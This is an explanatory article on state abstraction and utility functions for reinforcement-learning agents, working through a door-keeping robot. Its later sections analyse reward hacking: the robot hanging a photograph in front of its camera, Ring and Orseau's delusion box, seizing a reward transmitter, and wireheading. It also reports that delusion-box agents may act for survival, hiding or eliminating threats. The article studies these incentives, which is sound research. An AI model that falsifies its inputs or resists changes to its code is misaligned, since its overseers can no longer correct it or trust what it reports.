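# State abstraction and utility specification for agents with high-dimensional sensor input

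## Agents, sensor histories and state maps

State abstraction means treating many distinct situations as one, so that an agent has fewer to learn about. Utility specification means defining which outcomes are good. A designer supplies a function that gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses actions that maximize the expected total. Both tasks are easy in noughts and crosses, because the game has only a few thousand positions and a designer could list them and give each a number. A robot with a camera receives more distinct inputs than anyone could list, so it has to merge them, and its designer cannot score them one by one. Formal work on both problems comes mostly from decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from numerical rewards.

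### The loop of action and observation

The textbook chapter *2.1 Agents and Environments* uses the word "agent" for anything that acts in an environment, a worm or a lamp included. The agents that matter here are programs with sensors. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which is whatever its sensors deliver at that moment; for a camera this is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. In many set-ups a reward $r_t$ arrives as well, a number that forms part of the input. The agent then takes an action $a_t$, the environment answers with the next observation and reward, and the cycle starts again. The history is the full record up to the present:

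$$h_t = o_1 r_1 a_1 \, o_2 r_2 a_2 \ldots o_{t-1} r_{t-1} a_{t-1} \, o_t r_t$$

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) describes the environment as a probability distribution over the next input, given the history and the latest action, $P(o_{t+1} r_{t+1} \mid h_t a_t)$. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each history, $a_t = \Pi(h_t)$. One policy for a thermostat is "heat if the last reading was below 18 degrees".

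This description puts almost no limits on the environment, which may be random, change its rules, and react to something the agent did a thousand steps earlier. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) starts from much the same interface and does not assume that the world restarts from time to time, the way a video game does when the player loses. On this view, an agent in a complex setting is likely to be far simpler than its surroundings and has one unbroken stream of experience to learn from.

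### Decision processes, discounting and value

The best-understood environments are Markov decision processes, or MDPs. In an MDP, the agent sees the current state $s$, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on that state and the chosen action. The textbook section *12.5 Decision Processes* defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ and a reward function $R(s,a,s')$. In its smallest example, Sam is either healthy or sick and decides each weekend whether to relax or go to a party. Sam always enjoys the party more, but parties make illness more likely.

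To compare policies, one needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. The usual choice is the discounted sum

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1,$$

in which the discount factor $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works out, a reward of 1 that comes after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and after 17 steps 0.84. Discounting also keeps the total finite: at $\gamma = 0.99$ the whole future is worth at most 100 times the largest single reward. One can read $\gamma$ as the probability that the interaction goes on for another step. The discounted sum does carry an assumption about what the agent's goals are like. It leaves no room for complements, such as a left shoe that has value only if a right shoe follows, and designers normally shape the rewards until the assumption holds.

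Two functions then measure how good a situation is. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted total for an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Each defines the other:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big], \qquad V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$$

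For the best possible policy, $V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$, and the best action in $s$ is one with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$. Sam's numbers, with $\gamma = 0.8$, are as follows.

| State | Action | Chance of being healthy next | Reward now | $Q^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | relax | 0.95 | 7 | 35.10 |
| healthy | party | 0.7 | 10 | 35.71 |
| sick | relax | 0.5 | 0 | 23.81 |
| sick | party | 0.1 | 2 | 22.0 |

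When Sam is sick, partying gives an immediate reward of 2 and relaxing gives 0, but relaxing has the higher $Q^*$ because it makes Sam more likely to be healthy the next weekend. The best policy is therefore to party when healthy and relax when sick. Value iteration computes $Q^*$ by starting with a value of zero for both states and repeatedly applying the equation for $Q^*$. The values of the healthy and sick states are 10 and 2 after the first pass, 16.08 and 4.8 after the second, and 35.71 and 23.81 after a thousand. Every pass visits every state, which is easy with two states but infeasible with the number of states a camera can produce.

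The same equations hold for an environment of any kind if one puts histories where the states were:

$$Q^*(h_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{t+1} + \gamma V^*(h_{t+1}) \;\big|\; h_t, a_t\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over every possible next observation and reward, weighted by probability. Hutter points out that in Sam's case the same two unknowns appear on both sides of the equations, so one can solve for them. With histories, $h_{t+1}$ on the right is always longer than $h_t$ on the left, so the equations keep introducing new unknowns and never form a closed system.

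### Hidden states and beliefs

In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment has a physical state $w_t$ that obeys the Markov condition, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$ that depends on $w_t$, often with noise. An MDP is the special case in which the observation reveals the physical state. Murphy gives the example of a robot in a maze whose camera shows a door. The robot could see the same image from many places, and each may require a different action.

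What such an agent can keep is a belief state, the probability of each physical state given the history, $b_t(w) = p(w_t = w \mid h_t)$. The agent always knows its belief state, even when it does not know the physical state. After an action and a new observation, Bayes' rule gives the next one:

$$b_{t+1}(w') = \eta \; p(o_{t+1} \mid w') \sum_w p(w' \mid w,a_t)\, b_t(w)$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action, the factor in front of it weights that prediction by the likelihood of the new observation, and $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 03*, a robotics exercise, applies the rule to a robot that watches a door through an unreliable camera. The camera reports "open" with probability 0.6 when the door is open and 0.2 when it is closed. If the robot does nothing and gets one "open" report, its belief that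 the door is open rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The robot can also push the door open, with a 0.8 chance of success. After one push and a second "open" report, its belief is about 0.983, according to the University of Chicago solution.

The belief state contains everything in the history that helps the agent choose the best action. But to compute it, the agent must know the transition and observation probabilities beforehand, and Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable" in general.

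### Why raw histories defeat counting

A camera with 64 × 64 pixels and 256 grey levels can produce $256^{4096}$ different images, about $10^{9864}$. At thirty images a second, it would deliver about $10^{11}$ in a century. Most of the possible images are random noise that no real scene would cause, so the figure overstates the variety a robot will meet. But even a single view of a motionless room accounts for $2^{4096}$ images, about $10^{1233}$, if every pixel flickers between two neighbouring grey levels.

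The same difficulty arises with much smaller images. *1.5 Agent Design Space*, from the same textbook as the example of Sam's weekends, describes a program that reads handwritten digits from a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, each black or white. There are $2^{784}$ such grids, far too many for a table with an answer for each, so digit-reading programs use features of the image, such as line segments. Modern systems learn these features themselves.

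A history grows at every step, so an agent never has the same one twice, even if its only sensor is an on-off switch. The agent therefore can't learn the probability of a result by simply counting how often that result followed a given action after the same history, because there are no earlier occasions to count. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this as the feature that separates decision problems over histories from other problems with infinitely many states, where an agent may return to an earlier state.

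### State maps and their cells

Counting becomes possible once the agent treats many histories as the same. A state map is a function

$$\phi: \mathcal{H} \to \mathcal{S}, \qquad s_t = \phi(h_t),$$

from the set $\mathcal{H}$ of all histories to a set $\mathcal{S}$ of states, which for Hutter is finite and preferably small. The value $s_t$ is the agent's perceived state. Since the agent has its own history and its own map, it always knows its perceived state, whatever the physical state may be. All the histories that share a perceived state $s$ form a cell, $\phi^{-1}(s) = \{h : \phi(h) = s\}$, and every history belongs to exactly one cell. Some authors apply the map to raw states or single images in place of histories; the definition of a cell carries over unchanged.

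Hutter's *Feature Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives a toy example of how the choice of map affects reward prediction. The observations are fair coin flips, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one, so it can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. A map that discards the whole history has one cell, and the reward looks like a random draw from those four numbers. A map that keeps only the latest flip has two cells, and the reward is 0 or 2 after a 0 and 1 or 3 after a 1. A map that keeps the last two flips has four cells and determines the reward exactly, so keeping more flips would add cells without improving the prediction.

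For many problems a short summary of the history is sufficient in this sense. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, lists several:

- In chess against an opponent whose way of playing never changes, the current board is enough, so $\phi(h_t) = o_t$.
- For moving objects in classical physics, the positions at two successive moments are enough, since together they give the velocities.
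- In a clinical trial with unknown success rates, the agent needs only the count of each outcome, whatever the order in which the outcomes came.
- In a partially observed problem, the belief vector, which lists the probabilities in the belief state, is enough. It is a function of the history like any other summary, though one must round it to get finitely many states.

The identity map, $\phi(h) = h$, also always passes the test, but it is useless because it puts each history in its own cell.

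The formal version of "enough" is the Markov condition, now applied to perceived states. For a given history and action, one adds up the probabilities of all the observations that would land the agent in the same next cell. Call the result $P_\phi(s' r' \mid h, a)$. The perceived states are Markov if this number is the same for every history in a cell, so that some function $p$ satisfies

$$P_\phi(s' r' \mid h, a) = p(s' r' \mid s, a) \quad \text{for all } h \text{ with } \phi(h) = s$$

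In practice, a designer rarely knows a small summary that meets the condition. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a map that merges too much discards information the agent needs, while one that merges too little leaves so many state-action pairs that learning slows down. How much merging is too much depends on the task. Hutter observes that a driver can ignore tiny differences between two images, but the same differences may separate an original painting from a copy and change its price enormously. He proposes choosing the map by a score computed from the agent's experience.

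Memory is another constraint. An agent cannot reprocess its whole history at every step, so it usually has to compute the next perceived state from the current one and the latest action and observation. A map that keeps the last two coin flips allows this, but a map that returns only the flip before last does not, because the agent would need the latest flip at the next step and has not kept it. *2.1 Agents and Environments* gives the example of a program that buys toilet paper when the price falls well below its average over the past 20 days. The program must store 20 prices to compute that average exactly. It can instead store a single running estimate, which gives more weight to recent prices and is less sensitive to the price exactly 20 days ago. This estimate is probably good enough for shopping.

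Current work with neural networks uses the same idea but does not require a finite set. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the goal as learning a function from sequences of observations to a smaller representation space, on which the policy then operates.

### A robot that must keep a door shut

A robot with a 64 × 64 camera faces a door and has the task of keeping it shut. If the robot pushes the door in the closing direction during a step, the door is shut afterwards with probability 0.8. If nothing touches the door, draughts may open or close it, and it is shut afterwards with probability 0.5. The robot can also spend a step hanging a photograph of a shut door in front of its camera. It does not touch the door during that step, and from the next image onwards the camera shows a shut door, whether or not the real one is shut.

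The physical state consists of whether the door is shut and whether the photograph is in place. A simple state map takes the latest image and returns "shut" if it looks like a shut door and "open" otherwise. This reduces $10^{9864}$ images to two perceived states, so fifty pushes count as fifty trials of one action, enough for a fair estimate of how often pushing works. The map also puts histories that end with a view of the photograph in the same cell as histories that end with a view of a door that really is shut. Only the first group records the act of hanging the photograph, and a map with a third perceived state, "photograph up", would preserve this difference. The designer must still decide whether to score the door itself, the perceived state, or a variable in the robot's learned model of the room.

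## What a utility function can be defined over

A utility function assigns a number to each element of a set, called its domain. The designer of the door robot has at least seven domains to choose from. Any of the functions below could be read as "keep the door shut", but they score different things.

| Domain | A utility function for the door robot | Can the robot always evaluate it? |
|---|---|---|
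| physical states | 1 if the door is shut | no |
| observations | 1 if the latest image shows a shut door | yes |
| internal states | 1 if the robot's memory holds the entry "door shut" | yes |
| actions | 1 for every push | yes |
| whole histories | 1 if the latest image shows a shut door and the robot has never hung the photograph | yes |
| perceived states | 1 if the state map returns "shut" | yes |
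| model states | 1 if the variable "door shut" in the learned model is true | only as a probability |

Observations and actions are parts of the history, and a perceived state is a function of it. A utility function over any of these is therefore also a utility function over histories, though one that ignores most of its input. A utility function over physical states need not be, because the agent can have the same history whether a door is shut or open.

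### Cartesian world models

The online post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts agents by the domains of their utility functions. It assumes a sharp boundary between agent and environment, which it calls Cartesian. The physical state $w$ lies on the environment's side and the internal state $i$, which is whatever the agent stores, lies on the agent's side. Observations and actions cross the boundary. Four maps connect these things:

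- *observe* gives the probability of each observation in a given physical state. For the door robot, it describes what the camera shows with and without the photograph.
- *orient* gives the next internal state, based on the new observation and the old internal state.
- *decide* gives an action for each internal state.
- *execute* gives the probability of each next physical state, based on the current one and the action.

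A Cartesian world model consists of the four sets and every map except *decide*, which is the agent's policy. The map *orient* serves as a state map with limited memory. At each step the model yields a physical state, an internal state, an action and an observation. The agent maximizes the expected sum over time of a function of one or more of these. A partially observed decision process fits this scheme if the internal state is a belief state, *orient* is Bayes' rule, and the utility at step $t$ is the reward $R(w,a)$ times $\gamma^t$.

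One of the post's examples is a program that maximizes the number of paperclips in the universe and has only a computer to work with. The physical states are all the ways the universe could be. The observations are the images that a 1080 × 1920 monitor can display, and the actions are keystrokes and mouse movements. The utility function counts the paperclips in the physical state $w$. The screen may display information about that count, but a picture of a paperclip on the screen does not increase it.

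Twitch-bot is at the other extreme. It has no sensors, so its only observation is the empty one. It has a single internal state and two actions, to twitch or not to twitch. Its utility is 1 for a twitch at the first step and 0 for everything else. Twitching may affect the rest of the world, and *execute* describes those effects, but they don't change the utility.

According to the post, very few natural agents are like twitch-bot or have utilities over internal states, such as a robot that scores only its own inner peace. *Reward Function Design*, an online guide, describes rewards over internal states as uncommon in textbook reinforcement learning too. Utilities over observations are more common, and a game-playing program, for example, may value the score on the screen. Some utility functions need two arguments. A question-answering program has to score pairs of internal state and action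 because the right answer depends on the question.

In many toy problems, such as noughts and crosses, each physical state produces a distinct observation, so the designer can define utility over either the board or a picture of it with the same result. The choice matters when the sensors miss part of the state or the agent can interfere with them.

### Does an agent only ever maximize a function of its inputs?

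A simple argument against utility functions over physical states is that an agent can only value its inputs. Everything it can use to make a decision comes from its sensors or its memory, so any number it computes is a function of those inputs.

The premise is correct. Let $U$ be a utility function over physical states. An agent that cannot see the physical state can still compute the average of $U$ given its history:

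$$\tilde U(h_t) = \mathbb{E}[\,U(w_t) \mid h_t\,] = \sum_w b_t(w)\,U(w)$$

The induced function $\tilde U$ is defined over histories. It assigns each history $h_t$ the expected value of $U(w_t)$ when the physical state $w_t$ is distributed according to the belief state $b_t$. Under every policy, $\tilde U(h_t)$ and $U(w_t)$ have the same expected value. An agent that maximizes the expected value of $\tilde U$ therefore ranks all policies exactly as it would using $U$, and its choices depend only on its history.

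Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) use the same construction to turn a partially observed problem into an MDP whose states are beliefs. They illustrate beliefs with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal and looks different from the other three, which look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and an agent that would hit a wall stays where it is. At the start, the agent gives each of the three non-goal squares a probability of one third. It then moves east twice and sees a non-goal square both times. The probability it gives to the easternmost square rises from 0.333 to 0.450 and then to 0.736. If $U$ is 1 for that square and 0 for the others, the induced function takes the same three values, although the agent's view has not changed.

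Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks odd, because the agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". Their answer is that the beliefs come from a correct model of the environment and the sensors, so they match the true probabilities. One can put this as an equation. For any action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\tilde U(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,U(w_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a\,]$$

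The agent can raise the left side only by raising the right side, that is, by making good physical states more likely. If an action changes only what the sensors deliver, the agent's model includes this, and the agent gives the new observations correspondingly less weight.

The agent's inputs are evidence about what it values, so it need not value the inputs themselves. A doctor who knows a patient's temperature only from a thermometer still has no reason to dip the thermometer in cold water. The difference also appears when the agent learns something new about its sensors. If the door robot finds out that its camera has been stuck on one frame for an hour, $\tilde U$ falls, even though neither the image nor $U$ has changed. A utility function over images would give the same number before and after the discovery.

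A designer who defines utility over physical states also needs the robot's model to be right. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that hanging the photograph shuts the door. The induced function then gives that action the highest score, and the robot behaves just like one that values images.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) uses an induced function for reward machines, small automata that track an agent's progress through a task and give a reward when the agent moves from one stage to the next. An agent that detects the relevant events unreliably cannot be sure which stage it has reached, so the method keeps a probability for each stage and gives the expected reward over all possible transitions.

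### The door robot's choice

The door robot can now compare its actions. Its camera is accurate unless the photograph is in front of it. The table gives the probability of a good result after one step, which is also the expected utility if a good result has utility 1 and a bad one has utility 0.

| Action | Next image shows a shut door | Door is shut |
|---|---|---|
| push | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| hang the photograph | 1 | 0.5 |
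| do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best action is to hang the photograph if utility is defined over the latest image, and to push if it is defined over physical states. At a discount factor of 0.99, a robot with utility over images gets a total discounted utility of 100 if it hangs the photograph and 80 if it pushes at every step. Once the photograph is up, every action gives this robot the same utility, so it has no reason to touch the door again. For a robot with utility over physical states, pushing at every step is worth 80, while hanging the photograph first and pushing from then on is worth 79.7 because the robot loses one push.

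Changing the utilities assigned to images cannot fix the first robot, because no utility function over the latest image makes pushing the single best action. Let the utility be $c$ for an image of a shut door and $d$ for an image of an open one. If $c$ is greater than $d$, hanging the photograph yields $c$ for certain, while pushing has an expected utility of $0.8c + 0.2d$, which is less. If $d$ is greater than $c$, doing nothing beats pushing. If they are equal, the actions tie.

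The induced function succeeds because its argument includes the robot's actions. Two histories can both end with an image of a shut door. If the robot has just pushed, the door is shut and $\tilde U = 1$. If it has just hung the photograph, $\tilde U = 0.5$. Without the actions, the two histories are identical and must be assigned the same number, and the correct number depends on the robot's policy. If the robot always pushes on the first step, the door is shut whenever the image shows it shut. If it tosses a coin to choose between pushing and hanging, the door is shut in only 72% of those cases (0.65 out of 0.9). A designer who calculated the number for a robot that only pushed would set it to 1, and a robot that then maximized this number would hang the photograph.

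*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses a similar case in which an agent can stick small pictures of diamonds onto its own camera lens and so appear to have gathered diamonds. Whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a reward function over the whole history of actions and observations can avoid the problem by rewarding the agent for as long as it has followed that policy. According to the paper, this is rarely practical, since a designer who knew the policy could simply program it. The induced function doesn't prescribe a policy, but it requires a model that covers the photograph. Under either approach, the agent cannot tell success from failure if nothing in the history bears on whether the door is shut, because a belief state contains no more information than the history it summarizes.

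### Reward and utility over outcomes

A designer can also send the robot a reward instead of giving it a utility function. Suppose a person watches the door and, after each step, sends a 1 if it is shut and a 0 if it is not. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, points out that such a reward is tied only to a time. A robot that receives a 1 at step 12 cannot tell from the number what the reward was for.

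Decision theory attaches utilities to outcomes. In Leonard Savage's version, an act is a function from possible states of the world to outcomes. Pushing leads to the outcome "door shut" in those states in which the push works, and the agent weights the utility of each outcome by the probability of the states that lead to it. In Richard Jeffrey's version, probabilities and utilities both apply to propositions, such as "the door is shut". The desirability of a proposition $X$ is an average over the more specific propositions $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ into which it divides:

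$$\mathrm{des}(X) = \sum_i P(X_i \mid X)\,\mathrm{des}(X_i)$$

"The camera shows a shut door" is also a proposition, so it has a desirability. If a shut door is worth 1 and an open door 0, the proposition's desirability is 0.72 for the robot that tosses a coin. Likewise, $\tilde U(h)$ is the desirability of the proposition that history $h$ has occurred. Jeffrey's theory therefore lets an agent that values only the door assign a value to an image as evidence about the door.

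With a model and a utility function over outcomes, the robot can score a plan it has never tried, but with reward it must first learn which situations bring the number 1. Its experience may not be enough to tell. If the robot has only ever pushed the door, the reward has matched both the state of the door and the image every time. It would have to hang the photograph to find out which of the two the person's signal depends on.

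### Utilities over whole histories

The discounted sum of rewards is a utility function over histories, provided the rewards are part of the history. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI, a theoretical agent that learns by weighing all computable hypotheses about its environment, from reward sums to a much wider class of utility functions. They argue that decision theory should allow as many utility functions as possible, and that letting users specify the goal separately may help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Their main condition is continuity, which roughly requires histories that agree for long enough to have nearly the same utility. Without it, there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent gets $1 - 1/n$ for first ringing a bell at step $n$, and 0 for never ringing it. It can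 always do better by waiting another step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever.

A history can also end, so a designer who writes a utility function over histories has to choose a value for those that do. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and everything after the end counts as zero, as in the usual formula, then always choosing action 1 has an expected value of 1 and always choosing action 2 has an expected value of 2/3. If the designer instead assigned a utility of 2 to every history that ends, always choosing action 2 would have an expected value of 2, because the interaction would be certain to end at some point. Wyeth and Hutter also consider interpreting a hypothesis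 that gives no further predictions as a sign of ignorance rather than death.

Utility values also need to be bounded. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, studies utility functions over infinite sequences of observations, for an agent whose hypotheses include every computable environment. Under his assumptions, one of which he calls possibly "not-so-plausible", an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) avoids this problem by keeping the utility of every history between 0 and 1, and goes on to propose utilities over model states.

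A utility function over histories can express a wider range of tasks than a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Google DeepMind (2021) describes three ways to state a task without any reward, and asks which of these tasks such a reward can express: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For example, suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and must either shut the door in both or open it in both. If the state is just the room the robot is in, its total reward is a sum of one part for each room. The totals for "shut, shut" and "open, open" then add up to the same amount as the totals for "shut, open" and "open, shut", so the two acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. A utility function over histories can compare what the robot did in the two rooms. The designer could also enlarge the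 state to include the last action in the other room.

### The case for perceived states and the case for physical states

An agent can always evaluate a utility function defined over its perceived states. Once the state map exists, the function is a short table, and the designer can check every entry. It requires no model of how images are produced, so errors in such a model cannot affect it. A designer can also specify a goal by showing it. Edwards, Isbell and Takanishi (2016), in *Perceptual Reward Functions*, note that the usual rewards often require the designer to know the exact configuration the agent should reach. They instead describe the task with images and compute the reward from raw pixels.

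Utility can be defined over physical states because these are usually what designers care about. Someone who installs a robot to shut a door wants the door shut, not a photograph of a shut door. For this sort of reason, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* assumes that an advanced AI would have a utility function that "encodes value for states of affairs", and contrasts such an AI with an agent that only maximizes reward and may seize control of the reward signal. The drawback is that someone has to write the function down. The paperclip program's utility function is defined over the state of the entire universe, and *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* accepts that a real agent could only approximate it through abstractions.

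An agent can pursue something it does not perceive in some workable formal settings, so its inability to see the physical state is a weaker objection than it seems. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats problems in which the reward at every step counts, but the agent sees it only under certain conditions, for instance after it presses a button or while it works in an area with measuring instruments. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the agent never receives the reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by an experiment, though the experiment may mean giving up some reward. The post proves a bound on the agent's regret, the amount it loses compared with the best policy. Both settings need some reliable way to find out about the reward. For the door robot, this could be taking down the photograph and looking.

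The designer can make the door robot's two kinds of utility function agree if the state map keeps the right distinctions. If the map has a third perceived state, "photograph up", the designer can give it any utility below 0.8, and the robot will prefer to push and leave the photograph alone. But one number is not enough if the photograph is already up, because the door is then shut with probability 0.8 after a push and 0.5 otherwise. The map must therefore also record whether the latest action was a push. If the designer gives the two resulting states utilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the utility function over perceived states equals the induced function, and the robot keeps pushing even when it cannot see the door.

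## Utility over perceived states and the incentive to falsify them

A door robot whose utility is defined over images has an incentive to put a photograph in front of its camera, but a photograph always shows the same image. An agent with finer control over its sensors could make them produce any observation, and some utility functions would give it a reason to do so.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this case with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which stands between the world and the agent. They split the environment into the box and an "inner environment", which is everything else. At each step the inner environment produces an observation $o^e_t$, and the agent receives

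$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t), \qquad d_t: \mathcal{O} \to \mathcal{O},$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of possible observations. The agent writes the function $d_t$ itself. Each of its actions has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start the box runs the identity function, which changes nothing. The door robot's photograph corresponds to a function that returns an image of a shut door whatever the input.

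The agent does not know beforehand that its actions have two parts and has to find this out by exploring. $P$ is the probability it gives to the existence of a box. Ring and Orseau consider four agents, all modelled on AIXI, that differ only in what they score and how they weight the future.

| Agent | Utility at each step | Weight of future steps | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| reward-seeking | the reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | equal up to a fixed horizon, then zero | yes |
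| goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | halves with every step | yes |
| prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation, otherwise 0 | equal up to a fixed horizon, then zero | yes |
| knowledge-seeking | minus the prior probability of the history | only one step counts, a fixed distance ahead | not consistently |

### The reward-seeker's choice

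The reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let $r$ be the average reward per step the agent expects if it leaves the box alone.

Suppose the agent tries to use the box. If the box exists, it gets 1 per step, and if not, it gets at least 0, so the attempt is worth at least $P$. Now suppose it refuses. It gets $r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so refusing is worth at most $rP + (1-P)$. The box is certain to win once

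$$P > rP + 1 - P, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

For an agent that expects $r = 0.8$ from honest work, the threshold is $1/1.2$, or about 0.83. It is 0.67 at $r = 0.5$ and 0.99 at $r = 0.99$.

These bounds strongly favour refusal because they assume that trying to use a box that isn't there earns nothing, and that an honest agent in a world without a box earns a perfect score. If the agent could try the box and still earn $r$ in a world without one, trying would be worth $P + (1-P)r$, which is more than $r$ for any $P$ above zero. The threshold is therefore the latest point at which the agent turns to the box, and it may do so much earlier.

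The reward-seeking agent also gives up very little by using the box, because it can program the box to alter only the reward and let the rest of the observation through. It stays well informed about the world, even though it no longer needs to act there to earn reward.

### Goals, predictions and knowledge

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. It has a fixed function that checks its observations against a goal, and in this part of the paper it cannot alter its own code. It still uses the box. Let $n$ be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal, and let $l$ be the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal honestly. Because utility halves with every step, using the box is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-n}$ and reaching the goal honestly is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent therefore prefers the box when $P > 2^{\,n-l}$. A robot that needs ten steps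 to reach its charging station, but could fake the view of the station in one, would use the box if $P$ exceeded $2^{-9}$, about 0.2%. If faking the observations takes as many steps as reaching the goal, the threshold is 1 and, by this argument, the agent has no reason to cheat.

The incentive to falsify observations therefore comes from defining utility over them, not from reward as such. It remains even when the utility function is safely inside the agent.

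The prediction-seeking agent can program the box to show something perfectly predictable, such as a blank image at every step. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do so by counting its errors. The agent makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho$ errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability $\rho$, since each error rules out at least half of the probability on its remaining hypotheses. If the prior probability of "there is a box of some kind" were 1 in 1,000, about ten errors would be enough to establish it. A full description of the world behind the box has a far smaller prior probability, so learning it would take far more errors. The agent therefore discovers the box first, switches it on, and never needs to learn the rest of the description.

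The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. It gains from observations it did not expect, because these rule out hypotheses about its environment. Whatever the box shows comes from a program the agent wrote, so once the agent knows the box exists, it can learn nothing more from the display, but it can still learn from the inner environment. The agent may try the box, but constant use would cut it off from the informative observations it values.

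Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This goes too far for most purposes because, as *Model-based Utility Functions* objects, the agent has a very specialized utility function and designers want agents that do other things. For example, a robot that seeks only knowledge has no particular reason to keep a door shut. The agent is also easy to distract, because noise such as a flickering pixel surprises it as reliably as a discovery would. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that it works badly in random environments, where it pursues noise instead of working out which environment it is in.

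Ring and Orseau present most of this as "statements" with "arguments", and only occasionally as theorems with proofs. The threshold follows from simple arithmetic and holds for any prior over environments, but Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make $P$ sufficiently high. An agent that stopped exploring early might never reach that point. The statement about knowledge-seeking covers only an ideal version that already knows its true environment, and Ring and Orseau only expect the learning version to behave similarly. According to the online entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its own reward channel.

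The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper suggests that an agent that deludes itself may not be harmless. There the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box already gets a reward of 1 at every step, so only a change to its code can lower its total. In a special case with two possible programs, the agent and a "simpleton" that always gives itself zero, the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to survive. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe place to use the box, and it could make a place safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

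### Reward from a source within reach

Dewey argues in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning, applied in the real world, produces agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, which is not a human goal. Designers hope to align the agents' goal with human goals by rewarding only the results they want. Dewey expects this to fail. As *Model-based Utility Functions* summarizes his view, such agents will alter their environments to get reward whether or not their designers get what they intended.

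In the version of the door robot where a person watches the door and sends a 1 whenever it is shut, the robot could seize the transmitter and send the 1s itself. Its sensors would still correctly report what the transmitter sends. Shielding the camera and the wiring would not help, because the falsification happens out in the room.

### True and observed reward

When an agent falsifies its perceived state to increase its utility, researchers often call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats neglected food to stimulate their own brains through an electrode. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat it as one case of reward corruption, which can also happen by accident. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent scored highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, while losing every race. A household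 robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading.

Their model is a Markov decision process with two rewards. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, which expresses what the designer wants. The agent sees only the observed reward

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big),$$

where $C_s$ is the corruption function for that state. In an ordinary state $C_s$ returns its input unchanged. In the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret in true reward.

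"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first proves a "no free lunch" theorem. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which the true reward of every state is $1 - \dot R(s)$ and the corruption function is changed so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent therefore acts the same way in both environments. Its true rewards over $t$ steps in the two environments add up to exactly $t$, so whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. In the robot example, the agent cannot learn from experience whether the reward for standing in the shower is false, or whether that reward is correct and the one for baking cakes is false.

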